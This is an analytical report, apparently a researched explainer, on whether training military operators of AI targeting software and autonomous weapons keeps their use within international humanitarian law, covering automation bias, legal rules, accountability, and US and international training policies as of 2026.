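# Whether Operator Training Keeps Military AI Within the Law

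## What the claim about training means

Armed forces use software to find, identify and rank targets, and some of their weapons can attack without a further human decision. Governments that field these systems say trained operators and sound doctrine (official military guidance on conducting operations) will keep their use within the law of war. That law, also known as international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict.

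The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains an official version of the claim. It requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon functions as its commanders intend, and it requires the armed services to certify that operators have the training to use the weapon in accordance with the law of war. The first requirement concerns how the weapon works, and the second concerns how people behave. A crew can still attack an unlawful target with a weapon that works exactly as they intend.

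The claim about training amounts to a prediction that a properly trained operator would usually refuse to fire when a machine misidentifies a target. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified an approaching object as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radar. The operators had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the two crew members of a British military aircraft. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, observes that the operators could have overridden the machine, and attributes their failure to do so partly to a lack of proper training. Coco also describes a hypothetical version with newer technology, in which a drone on patrol identifies a vehicle as military and requests permission to fire. The operator agrees, and the vehicle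 turns out to be a civilian car.

### Weapons, recommendations and operators

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

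Academic writers more often classify weapons by whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes a target and a person must approve the attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless the person stops it. Crews can run the Patriot either way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* uses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, to show that hardware alone does not determine the category. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack. A change of policy could immediately make it an autonomous weapon.

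American policy does not forbid this, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that the directive does not require a human in the loop. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Just Security notes has no formal or agreed definition. In mid-2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Targeting doctrine had already been revised in April, and Bloomberg journalists reported in June (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV) that the revision foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Approving attacks and monitoring them require different skills, whichever role humans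 end up having. A person who approves attacks has to refuse bad recommendations, while a person who monitors has to notice a bad attack already under way and stop it in time.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, but the older ones followed hand-written rules, while the newer ones learn patterns from data. One example is Lavender, an Israeli system that outsiders know mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. It gives people a risk score based on their calls, messaging, social-media connections and changes of address, and ranks them for possible attack.

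Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one kind of system often fail to carry over to another. With autonomous weapons, they worry mostly about reliability. With target recommendations, they worry that people will hand over decisions about who lives or dies, and that the way a screen presents a recommendation will bias them towards accepting it. Claims about training often fail to carry over too, because users of different systems make their legal judgements at different times. The operator of an autonomous weapon makes most of them before launch, when choosing the area, the hours and the type of target. Some drones now carry software that finishes an attack after the radio link has failed, when nobody can call it off. The user of a decision-support system makes these judgements at the screen, one recommendation at a time.

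Human-machine teaming is the division of a task between people and machines, along with the procedures and interfaces that connect them. For example, one pilot might direct several uncrewed aircraft. Wood and colleagues expect each additional aircraft to increase the pilot's mental load, and they expect pressure to reduce the human's role because it slows the fighting. In any such team, the operator runs or supervises the system and the commander authorises the use of force. The two may have had quite different training.

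### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An operator may follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did, which psychologists call an error of commission. An operator may also overlook something because the machine raised no alert, which is an error of omission. For example, nobody may look for civilians near a target because the software marked none. Coco uses a separate term, complacency, for assuming that a system is working and no longer checking, but treats both automation bias and complacency as forms of over-trust.

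People tend to watch a system less closely the more reliable it has been, so good engineering can make over-trust worse. Workload adds to the problem. Coco suggests that military hierarchy does too, because an operator may hesitate to contradict a system on which the organisation has spent a great deal of money. Warning operators is not enough, since pilots in aviation experiments over-trusted automated systems even when they knew the systems could fail.

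The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. In air defence this can be just as deadly. Coco calls it undertrust and cites it as one reported reason the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. An instructor who simply tells operators to doubt the machine may therefore prevent some accidents but cause others.

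What the claim about training needs is calibrated reliance: following the system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. A little algebra shows how this differs from general suspicion. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are correct, *a* the chance that an operator approves a correct one, and *b* the chance that the operator approves a wrong one. Then the share of approved attacks that hit the wrong target is

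(1 − *p*)*b* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are correct. An operator who approves everything carries out 10 wrong attacks in 100. A second operator, who has learned only to be suspicious, rejects a fifth of the recommendations at random. This operator carries out 8 wrong attacks in 80, still one in ten, and gives up 18 correct ones. A third operator approves 90 percent of the correct recommendations and 30 percent of the wrong ones, and so carries out 81 correct attacks and 3 wrong ones, or about one wrong attack in 28. The share of wrong attacks falls only when the approval rate for wrong recommendations drops proportionally more than the rate for correct ones. Lower reported trust in a system after a course is therefore not evidence of progress on its own.

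### Three rules that bear on the decision

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the three rules that matter most at the moment of attack. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it regards distinction and proportionality as binding under customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, combatants must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at military objectives. If they are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat the person as one. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, gives the example of an imaginary drone that loiters over an area and dives on armoured vehicles. In tests, it recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus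 in ten for one. The share of its attacks that hit buses depends on the traffic. If the drone meets equal numbers of buses and armoured vehicles, the share is about 9 percent. If it meets ten buses for every armoured vehicle, the share is about half. The test results are the same in both places, so the person who launches the drone needs to understand them to judge how often it is likely to hit buses.

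The rule of proportionality applies even when the target is plainly military. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A tank is a military objective both in an open field and on a city street, but attacking it on the street may be unlawful. The Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical weapon with 24 hours to search 100 square miles for tanks. A commander who releases it cannot know whether it will find a tank in a field or on a city street, and may be unable to weigh the likely harm.

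The rules on precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to take practical steps. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The operator of the imaginary drone could launch it at night, when school buses are empty, program it to stay 500 feet away from schools, and fit a smaller munition in towns. The Lieber Institute article adds that operators can take such measures only if the designers have built in the controls and the operators have had appropriate training on the weapon. The claim about training has its strongest legal basis here, because an operator who does not know about the school buses has no reason to take any of these steps.

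The duty to take precautions depends heavily on what is "feasible". An operator with one minute can perhaps look at a second camera view and do little else. But the duty also falls on planners, and someone else had already decided how many recommendations that operator would have to handle in an hour. Training the operator doesn't change that decision.

### Errors and violations

An error is a mistaken identification, assessment or engagement. A violation is conduct that breaks a rule of the law of war. People often confuse the two when they talk about AI and civilian deaths, but either can happen without the other. Combatants must make reasonable assessments in good faith, from the information they have or reasonably should have at the time. They are not strictly liable for every civilian they harm. In Coco's drone scenario, that leaves four possibilities.

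| Case | What happens | Error by the operator? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful and correct | The operator checks the label against a second camera view. The vehicle is military, no civilians are near it, and the operator approves the attack. | No | No |
| Honest, reasonable mistake | Every check that time allows supports the label. The vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. | Yes | No |
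| Unlawful carelessness | The operator approves without glancing at a second camera view, open on the same desk, that shows a family getting into the car. | Usually | Yes |
| Deliberate unlawful attack | The operator can see that the car is civilian and approves anyway. | No | Yes |

The third row includes "usually" because a careless operator can be lucky. An operator who skips a feasible check has failed to take precautions even if the vehicle turns out to be full of soldiers.

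Teaching operators about the machine can help with the cases in the two middle rows, but not with those in the last, where the operator already knows the truth. The remedy there, if there is one, lies in discipline and in what soldiers believe they may do. The four rows also distinguish two results that a government might report, fewer honest mistakes and fewer violations. A military that halved its honest mistakes would save lives without reducing its number of violations. The directive uses a third measure, the "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. This covers honest mistakes, but a deliberate attack on civilians does not fit easily under it, since the attacker intended it.

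A case of over-trust belongs in the third row rather than the second when the operator had a reason to doubt the machine and a feasible way to check. A wrong approval looks like a reasonable mistake if the system had performed well, nothing contradicted it and time was running out. It looks careless if a second sensor disagreed, or if the operator knew that the software confused buses with armoured vehicles. Training adds to what operators know, or should know, and so makes some mistakes harder to excuse, a legal effect that its advocates seldom mention. If a military put someone at the screen without that training, it is more natural to ask what the people who did so should have known.

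### Criminal responsibility

Whether an attack broke the law of war is a separate question from whether a particular person committed a war crime. To prove a war crime, prosecutors must normally show that the person had a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about whether an operator who trusted a machine too much can have had one.

The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires intent and knowledge, so a person can be guilty of intentionally attacking civilians only if they were at least aware that civilians were there. An operator who honestly believed a machine's mistaken assessment that there were none lacked that awareness. The belief need not be reasonable, although judges may take a wildly unreasonable one as a sign of dishonesty. Coco concludes that automation bias will negate the required knowledge in most cases. The separate crime of launching an attack that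 causes clearly excessive civilian harm would also be hard to prove, because the accused must have judged the harm excessive, and an operator who accepted the machine's picture of the scene probably made no such judgment.

McFarland, another legal scholar, has proposed reading "knowledge" to include wilful blindness, where a person realises that something is very probably true and avoids confirming it. No ICC decision has adopted that reading, and Coco doubts that it would suffice, since the intent to attack civilians could still be missing. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did accept a lower standard, recklessness, which covers a person who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. That would cover an operator who suspected that the label was wrong and fired anyway, but not one who suspected nothing, so an operator's defence would be stronger the more completely they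 trusted the machine.

A negligence standard would close most of this gap, because operators could be liable for missing what a reasonable person would have noticed. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider this standard for crimes involving autonomous weapons, or even liability without proof of any mental element, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. One argument for this is deterrence. Some early experiments found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions, but researchers dispute the conclusion.

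Prosecuting the commander is not much easier. On the orthodox view, command responsibility covers crimes by human subordinates, and a weapon is not a subordinate. If the operator lacked the necessary state of mind, it is doubtful that there is any crime for the commander to answer for. The scholars Buchan and Tsagourias would separate the forbidden act from the guilt of the person who carried it out, but their approach has so far found no support in practice or case law. A lack of convictions is therefore weak evidence that training keeps military AI within the law, because courts could acquit every operator even in a war in which over-trust had killed a large number of civilians.

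### What has to happen for training to work

Between a course and a lower number of violations lie six steps, and the claim about training depends on all of them.

1. The military delivers the training to the people who will actually use the system, and to the commanders who authorise attacks.
2. Those people learn it, including the particular ways in which their system goes wrong.
3. They retain it months later, when they are tired, frightened and short of time.
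4. It changes how they rely on the machine, and in the right direction, so that they reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting correct ones at the same rate.
5. The change stops wrong engagements. For this the operator needs some information that the machine has missed or misread, enough time to use it, and a working way to refuse or abort.
6. Fewer wrong engagements mean fewer violations. This holds to the extent that the violations came from carelessness at the screen, and fails to the extent that they came from deliberate attacks or from orders higher up.

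The claim fails if any one of the steps fails. Even an excellent course does not help an operator whose screen shows only the machine's conclusion, because the fifth step fails however well the first four went. Coco makes the related point that training can reduce both over-trust and undertrust, but cannot remove the danger without organisational and technical measures.

Each kind of evidence covers only part of this sequence. Official documents can establish that a military ordered a course, and sometimes that the course took place. A written test shows what people learned, usually soon afterwards. Experiments are best suited to the fourth step, since the experimenter knows which recommendations are wrong and can count how often people follow them, but any wrong engagement they prevent is simulated, and the participants are in no danger. Accident investigators work backwards from a real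 engagement that went wrong. They can often find where the sequence failed, but they learn little about crews who avoided an accident by overriding the machine. Reports from wars describe real deaths, but seldom reveal what the operator saw or how long the operator had trained. Studies of law-of-war teaching relate it to soldiers' attitudes or conduct, but most involve no machine.

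## What governments require and what training they deliver

The oldest commitments to training are in treaties. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires member states to have legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders, including on what to teach the troops. Article 83 requires states to include the Geneva Conventions and the protocol in military instruction, in peacetime as well as in war. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure that the people under them know their obligations, and to prevent, stop and report breaches.

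A military could fulfil all these duties without teaching anyone how a targeting program fails. The articles require knowledge of the law, but a soldier who can recite the rule of distinction may not know that a drone confuses buses with armoured vehicles. Article 82 provides legal advice for commanders "at the appropriate level", not for every operator, and a Patriot crew with a minute to decide has to act without it. Any duty to understand the machine has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the rules on precautions or a state's own policy. The United States is not a party to the protocol, so its treaty duty to teach the law comes from the 1949 Geneva Conventions.

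Treaties and policies are evidence of what governments intend. Training records are evidence of the training they provide, not of its results. None of the instruments below requires a government to publish how often its trained operators approve wrong targets.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense directive of January 2023, numbered 3000.09, divides responsibility for training among several officials.

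| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness | Set and oversee training policy for individuals, units and staffs |
| The armed services | Certify operators, and review training periodically so that operators and commanders understand a system's limits, including when an enemy interferes with it |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Develop joint doctrine and training |
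| Combatant commanders, who run operations | Use each system in a way that is consistent with its operators' training |
| Three senior officials who approve new autonomous weapons | Verify, before the military fields a weapon, that its interface, doctrine and training allow lawful use |

The duty in the last row is the most demanding, because it requires some evidence that the training works. The interface, doctrine and training must "have been demonstrated to allow" commanders and operators to use the weapon with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But the directive does not define a demonstration, and it sets no number of trials, pass mark or maximum rate of wrong approvals. Its glossary includes human error among the causes of failure and describes minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives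 no figure for "acceptable". Two panels of officials could watch the same crew approve one wrong target in 30, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply with the directive.

Many systems are exempt from that review, including all semi-autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons that defend an occupied base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are objects, such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery defending an airfield would probably qualify, even though people have died because Patriot crews trusted the system. The services must still certify such crews, but the three senior officials do not have to verify beforehand that the training works.

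The directive may not require any training for users of target-recommendation software. It covers weapons that point out or prioritise targets for an operator, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, and a stand-alone program that ranks people or buildings on a screen probably isn't a weapon. According to Just Security, it is also unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

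The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver and, through 2029, send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can therefore learn that a weapon skipped the review, but they could not judge from a list of approvals how well its crews perform.

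Another gap appears when a system changes after the military has fielded it. The directive requires further testing of software changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features, but it requires only periodic review of the training. An operator could therefore spend months using an updated recognition model that makes different mistakes from the ones the course covered. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports a call at UN consultations in January for changes to AI systems to trigger new training, which would address this gap.

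### International commitments

The US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. It covers military AI in general, including target-recommendation software as well as weapons. Under provision G, states should train the people who use these systems, and those who approve their use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do. The training should enable them to make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This aim is close to the calibrated reliance that the claim about training depends on, and it applies to commanders as well as operators. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service. But it is not legally binding and sets up no inspections, so no one is required to check whether those states provide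 the training.

Diplomats in Geneva have been negotiating similar wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus, has handled the talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The group had already agreed in 2023 that operators must have adequate training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

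The GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), is more specific. It says states should provide guidance, training and instructions to operators and those in the chain of command. It also says they should train personnel to understand the capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomous functions "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". A course in a desert might therefore not be enough for operators who will use the weapon in a port. A separate clause says states should take measures against automation bias "as much as possible", but doesn't name any.

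The draft says states *must* ensure individual accountability and have effective ways to investigate incidents that may involve violations, but only that they *should* train operators. If a treaty adopted this wording, a state would break it by having no means of investigating a suspicious strike, but not by putting untrained operators in charge of the weapon. Using untrained operators might still breach older duties, such as the duty to take precautions.

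Other clauses would reduce the number of things an operator has to get right. The draft encourages states to limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wanted to go further. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It complained that the July draft had dropped this restriction. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while. The bus may be a lawful target then, but protected again if it has returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to change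 status. The operator of a weapon that attacks only tanks would still have to consider nearby civilians, but would have one less difficult judgement to learn.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gave a summary that included measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability. The December draft had placed training under those two headings. But Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The December wording is therefore only a guide to what states finally accepted.

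States also disagree about what they accepted. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that the elements should not be read as requiring constant direct human control and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. A state with this view could agree to every clause on training and then decide for itself what role its operators have.

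The treaty's review conference met for five days in November and ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. The binding international duties to train are likely to remain those of 1949 and 1977 for at least the next two years, and neither mentions software.

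### Britain, India and Australia

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, so they cover a program that recommends targets even if it isn't a weapon. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. The publication puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs, and the ministry's explanation of it adds that personnel must be suitably trained and competent.

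On paper, the British rules close the largest gap in the American directive. They also make it easier to find someone to ask when a unit receives a tool without a training course. But their requirement for "appropriate" understanding, like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", doesn't specify how much is enough. That depends on the task and the system, and someone has to decide it. The rules show that Britain imposes a wider duty, but not that British operators reject more wrong recommendations than American ones.

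*AI on the Frontline*, a policy memo from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that India deployed Akashteer, an AI-powered air-defence network, in 2024 before it had fully codified the procedures for using it. According to the memo, the early deployment gave India a short-term advantage. That is a serious argument for deploying first, since a country that expects air attacks may prefer an imperfectly understood network to none. But it leaves instructors with no settled procedure to teach. If two crews have improvised different ways of checking a doubtful target, a later investigator will also find it hard to say which crew departed from its training.

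Australian units face a milder version of the problem. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, offers five draft procedures for units to adapt because formal doctrine does not yet provide any. Even with a national policy in place, units can wait years for instructions on using a particular system.

### American changes in 2026

In its targeting doctrine, revised in April, the Pentagon instructs the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use, and cautions in an appendix that automation does not replace human thinking.

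The same document says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. An instructor could teach from this that operators should be careful, but not what they should do differently when the software recommends a target and they have 40 seconds left to decide.

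Outsiders cannot easily check whether other parts of the doctrine fill this gap, because the Pentagon has not released it, although it is unclassified. The latest public edition dates from 2018. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, told Bloomberg that the revision drew on several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons. Exercises could reveal whether operators catch errors, but without the results, the statement establishes only that the military consulted them.

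The presidential memorandum followed in early June. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) described it on 8 June as an order to the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed in early September. By early December there was no sign of a published revision, and the January 2023 text remained the public version. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the revision. The law requires it to notify the defence committees of a change within 30 days, which is separate from publication.

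The update could change training considerably. It could extend the certification requirement to stand-alone recommendation software, or require new training after major software updates. It could also shorten the senior review, the only stage at which the directive requires officials to verify that the training has been demonstrated. Just Security recommends that the update cover AI used earlier in the targeting process, because most of the autonomy may no longer be in the weapon itself.

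The Pentagon is planning a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together its scattered drone programmes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operating capability. The planners intended to instruct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January.

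Dedicated career fields could help with retention. An operator who works with drones for ten years has more chances to learn how they fail than one who takes a course between two unrelated postings. For now, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a separate joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces rapidly and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than it costs to attack or defend. The quoted mission doesn't include the law of war or operators' judgement, although the directive's general duties would still apply.

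Hegseth's September memo on defences against drones also emphasises speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. Under the memo, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which depends partly on training. That is a better standard than the number of deliveries. But anyone who rejects a request, even for lack of trained operators, must provide a signed explanation and treat delay itself as a risk. The report mentions no deadline for training the operators.

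### What reaches the operators

The clearest recent order to deliver training comes from the US Marine Corps, which in 2026 instructed every Marine to complete a Basic AI Course on its online learning platform by 31 December. Marines who join later have 12 months from the end of entry-level training. The service records each completion in its personnel system, so it should be able to report early in 2027 how many Marines finished.

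Even a 100 percent completion rate would mainly be evidence for the first of the six steps that connect a course with fewer violations. A course for every Marine, from cooks to drone pilots, can explain that AI can be wrong even when it reports high confidence, but it has little room to cover the mistakes that one target-recognition system makes at dusk. A drone pilot who uses that system also needs a course on it, with practice at rejecting its recommendations. Officer education, including the AI teaching at the US Military Academy at West Point, has the same limit because future commanders receive it years before they learn which systems their units will use.

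Auditors have approached the question mostly by examining staffing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce and had no timetable for doing so. That makes training difficult to plan. However, the audit covered workforce management and did not test whether the operators of a particular weapon were competent. A more informative audit would check whether the people who used a targeting system during an operation were certified to use it, although this would still measure only whether training was delivered.

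In March 2026 Defense One reported two concerns about AI models already in military use. Its sister publication, Washington Technology, carried the story as *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worried that people would use its tools without the training to evaluate their output. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, worried instead that military users might become too dependent on a single untrustworthy supplier. Both concerns are about over-reliance, but only Anthropic's has much to do with training. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so it had an interest in stressing the danger, but it was also admitting a limitation of its own product, which is a reason to take the concern seriously. The report is evidence that a supplier saw a gap in training, but it contains no count of untrained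 users.

General-purpose models make the gap harder to close. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, points out that the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly, and argues that this calls for new investment in training to prevent over-trust. An operator who knows when a model misreads satellite images may not know when it will produce a false detail in a summary of an intelligence report. Secrecy also limits training, because instructors cannot warn students about biases that nobody has been able to look for. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, warns that the military has difficulty inspecting companies' proprietary targeting algorithms for biases that could cause them to mistake civilians for military targets.

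The Pentagon has also reduced the staff who could have helped with this teaching. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose work included analysing past strikes and supporting training across the department. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the centre and the policy office responsible for reducing civilian harm. Congress had written the centre into law, which makes it hard to abolish formally but does not guarantee it enough staff to do the work.

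The Pentagon's later public statements emphasise doctrine. In June 2026 the Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revised targeting doctrine focused more on mitigating civilian harm, and called this one of its "key updates". The new content could be valuable, but somebody still has to turn it into lessons. The statement did not address the loss of staff whose job was to help do that.

Some targeting experts hope that software can do part of this work. One suggestion in the Bloomberg report is to check proposed targets automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. If a map marked a proposed military target as a school, an operator would have a reason to stop, even without special training in spotting schools from the air.

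An article in Lawfare, written after the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, blames the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", whether or not AI had a part in it. If that is correct, the planners who compile and check target lists most need new instructions, and training the operator who receives the finished list would come too late in the process.

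## What theory says a trained operator can and cannot catch

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines long before armed forces had software that recommends targets. Their theory gives reasons to expect some kinds of training to work better than others. It does not predict how often a trained soldier will approve a wrong target, because the people studied were mostly radar operators, pilots and workers in industrial plants.

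### Supervising a machine that is usually right

The classic account is Bainbridge's (1983) *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and cockpits. It points out that engineers who consider the operator unreliable still leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and both become harder as the machine improves.

Skills and knowledge fade without use. A worker who once ran a plant by hand and now watches a screen may be out of practice when the automatic controls fail, just when the plant needs an unusually skilled operator. Bainbridge argued that people develop knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that those who get only classroom instruction will probably not understand or remember much. There was also concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their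 years of manual work, which their successors would lack. Similarly, an analyst who spent years compiling target files by hand knows what a thin file looks like, but one who has only reviewed the software's files may not.

Checking a machine that is better than its checker is harder still. If engineers installed a computer because human judgement was inadequate, the person watching it has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives a military example. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an American aircraft carrier, a computer flies the aircraft, because pilots who correct it by hand make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. Operators who review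 targets have a better chance of catching errors than these pilots do, since they may have information the software lacks, such as a radio report that a family has just moved into a building.

Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for dealing with trouble, as well as using simulators to give trainees experience of rare events. Operators of a machine that seldom fails get almost no practice on the job at handling failures, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. When new software is more accurate, a defence ministry may therefore need to lengthen the training course rather than shorten it.

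Attention is also limited. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, trace this research to Mackworth's wartime studies of radar operators. They report that even intensive training does not keep elite military personnel highly vigilant indefinitely, and that lifeguards in complex conditions can begin to miss things within five minutes. They describe the limit as biological, but also report that experience helps and that short breaks restore attention quickly, so a good duty roster might achieve what a course cannot. Making operators record what they see is less promising. Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and an operator could similarly tick a box marked "checked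 for civilians" without taking in what is on the display.

Vigilance research applies best to a crew monitoring an autonomous weapon on a quiet night. For an overloaded analyst with a queue of recommendations, the relevant research is on complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not disappear with simple practice. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

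That conclusion damages the claim about training less than it seems to, because a course that stopped a third of wrong approvals would be valuable even if automation bias remained. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training and similar aids as inconsistent, which leaves room for some courses to work. In medicine, experience offers partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which wrong advice reduced inexperienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from 80 to 20 percent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82 to 46 percent. It is also uncertain how far the theory applies to decisions about killing. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports an experiment on approving strikes that found no automation bias.

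### Sensitivity and threshold

The operator can also be seen as a detector of wrong recommendations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying people who oversee AI with signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology. The theory separates an operator's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, from their threshold, meaning how suspicious they must be before they reject one.

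In an invented example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The operator rejects 40 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones. The operator therefore stops 40 wrong attacks, lets 60 through and rejects 180 correct recommendations.

In the simplest version of the theory, each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the operator. The right and wrong ones form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the wrong ones looking more suspicious on average. Sensitivity, or *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

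*d′* = *z*(share of wrong ones rejected) − *z*(share of right ones rejected).

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. In the example, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84, so *d′* is 0.59, which means the curves overlap heavily.

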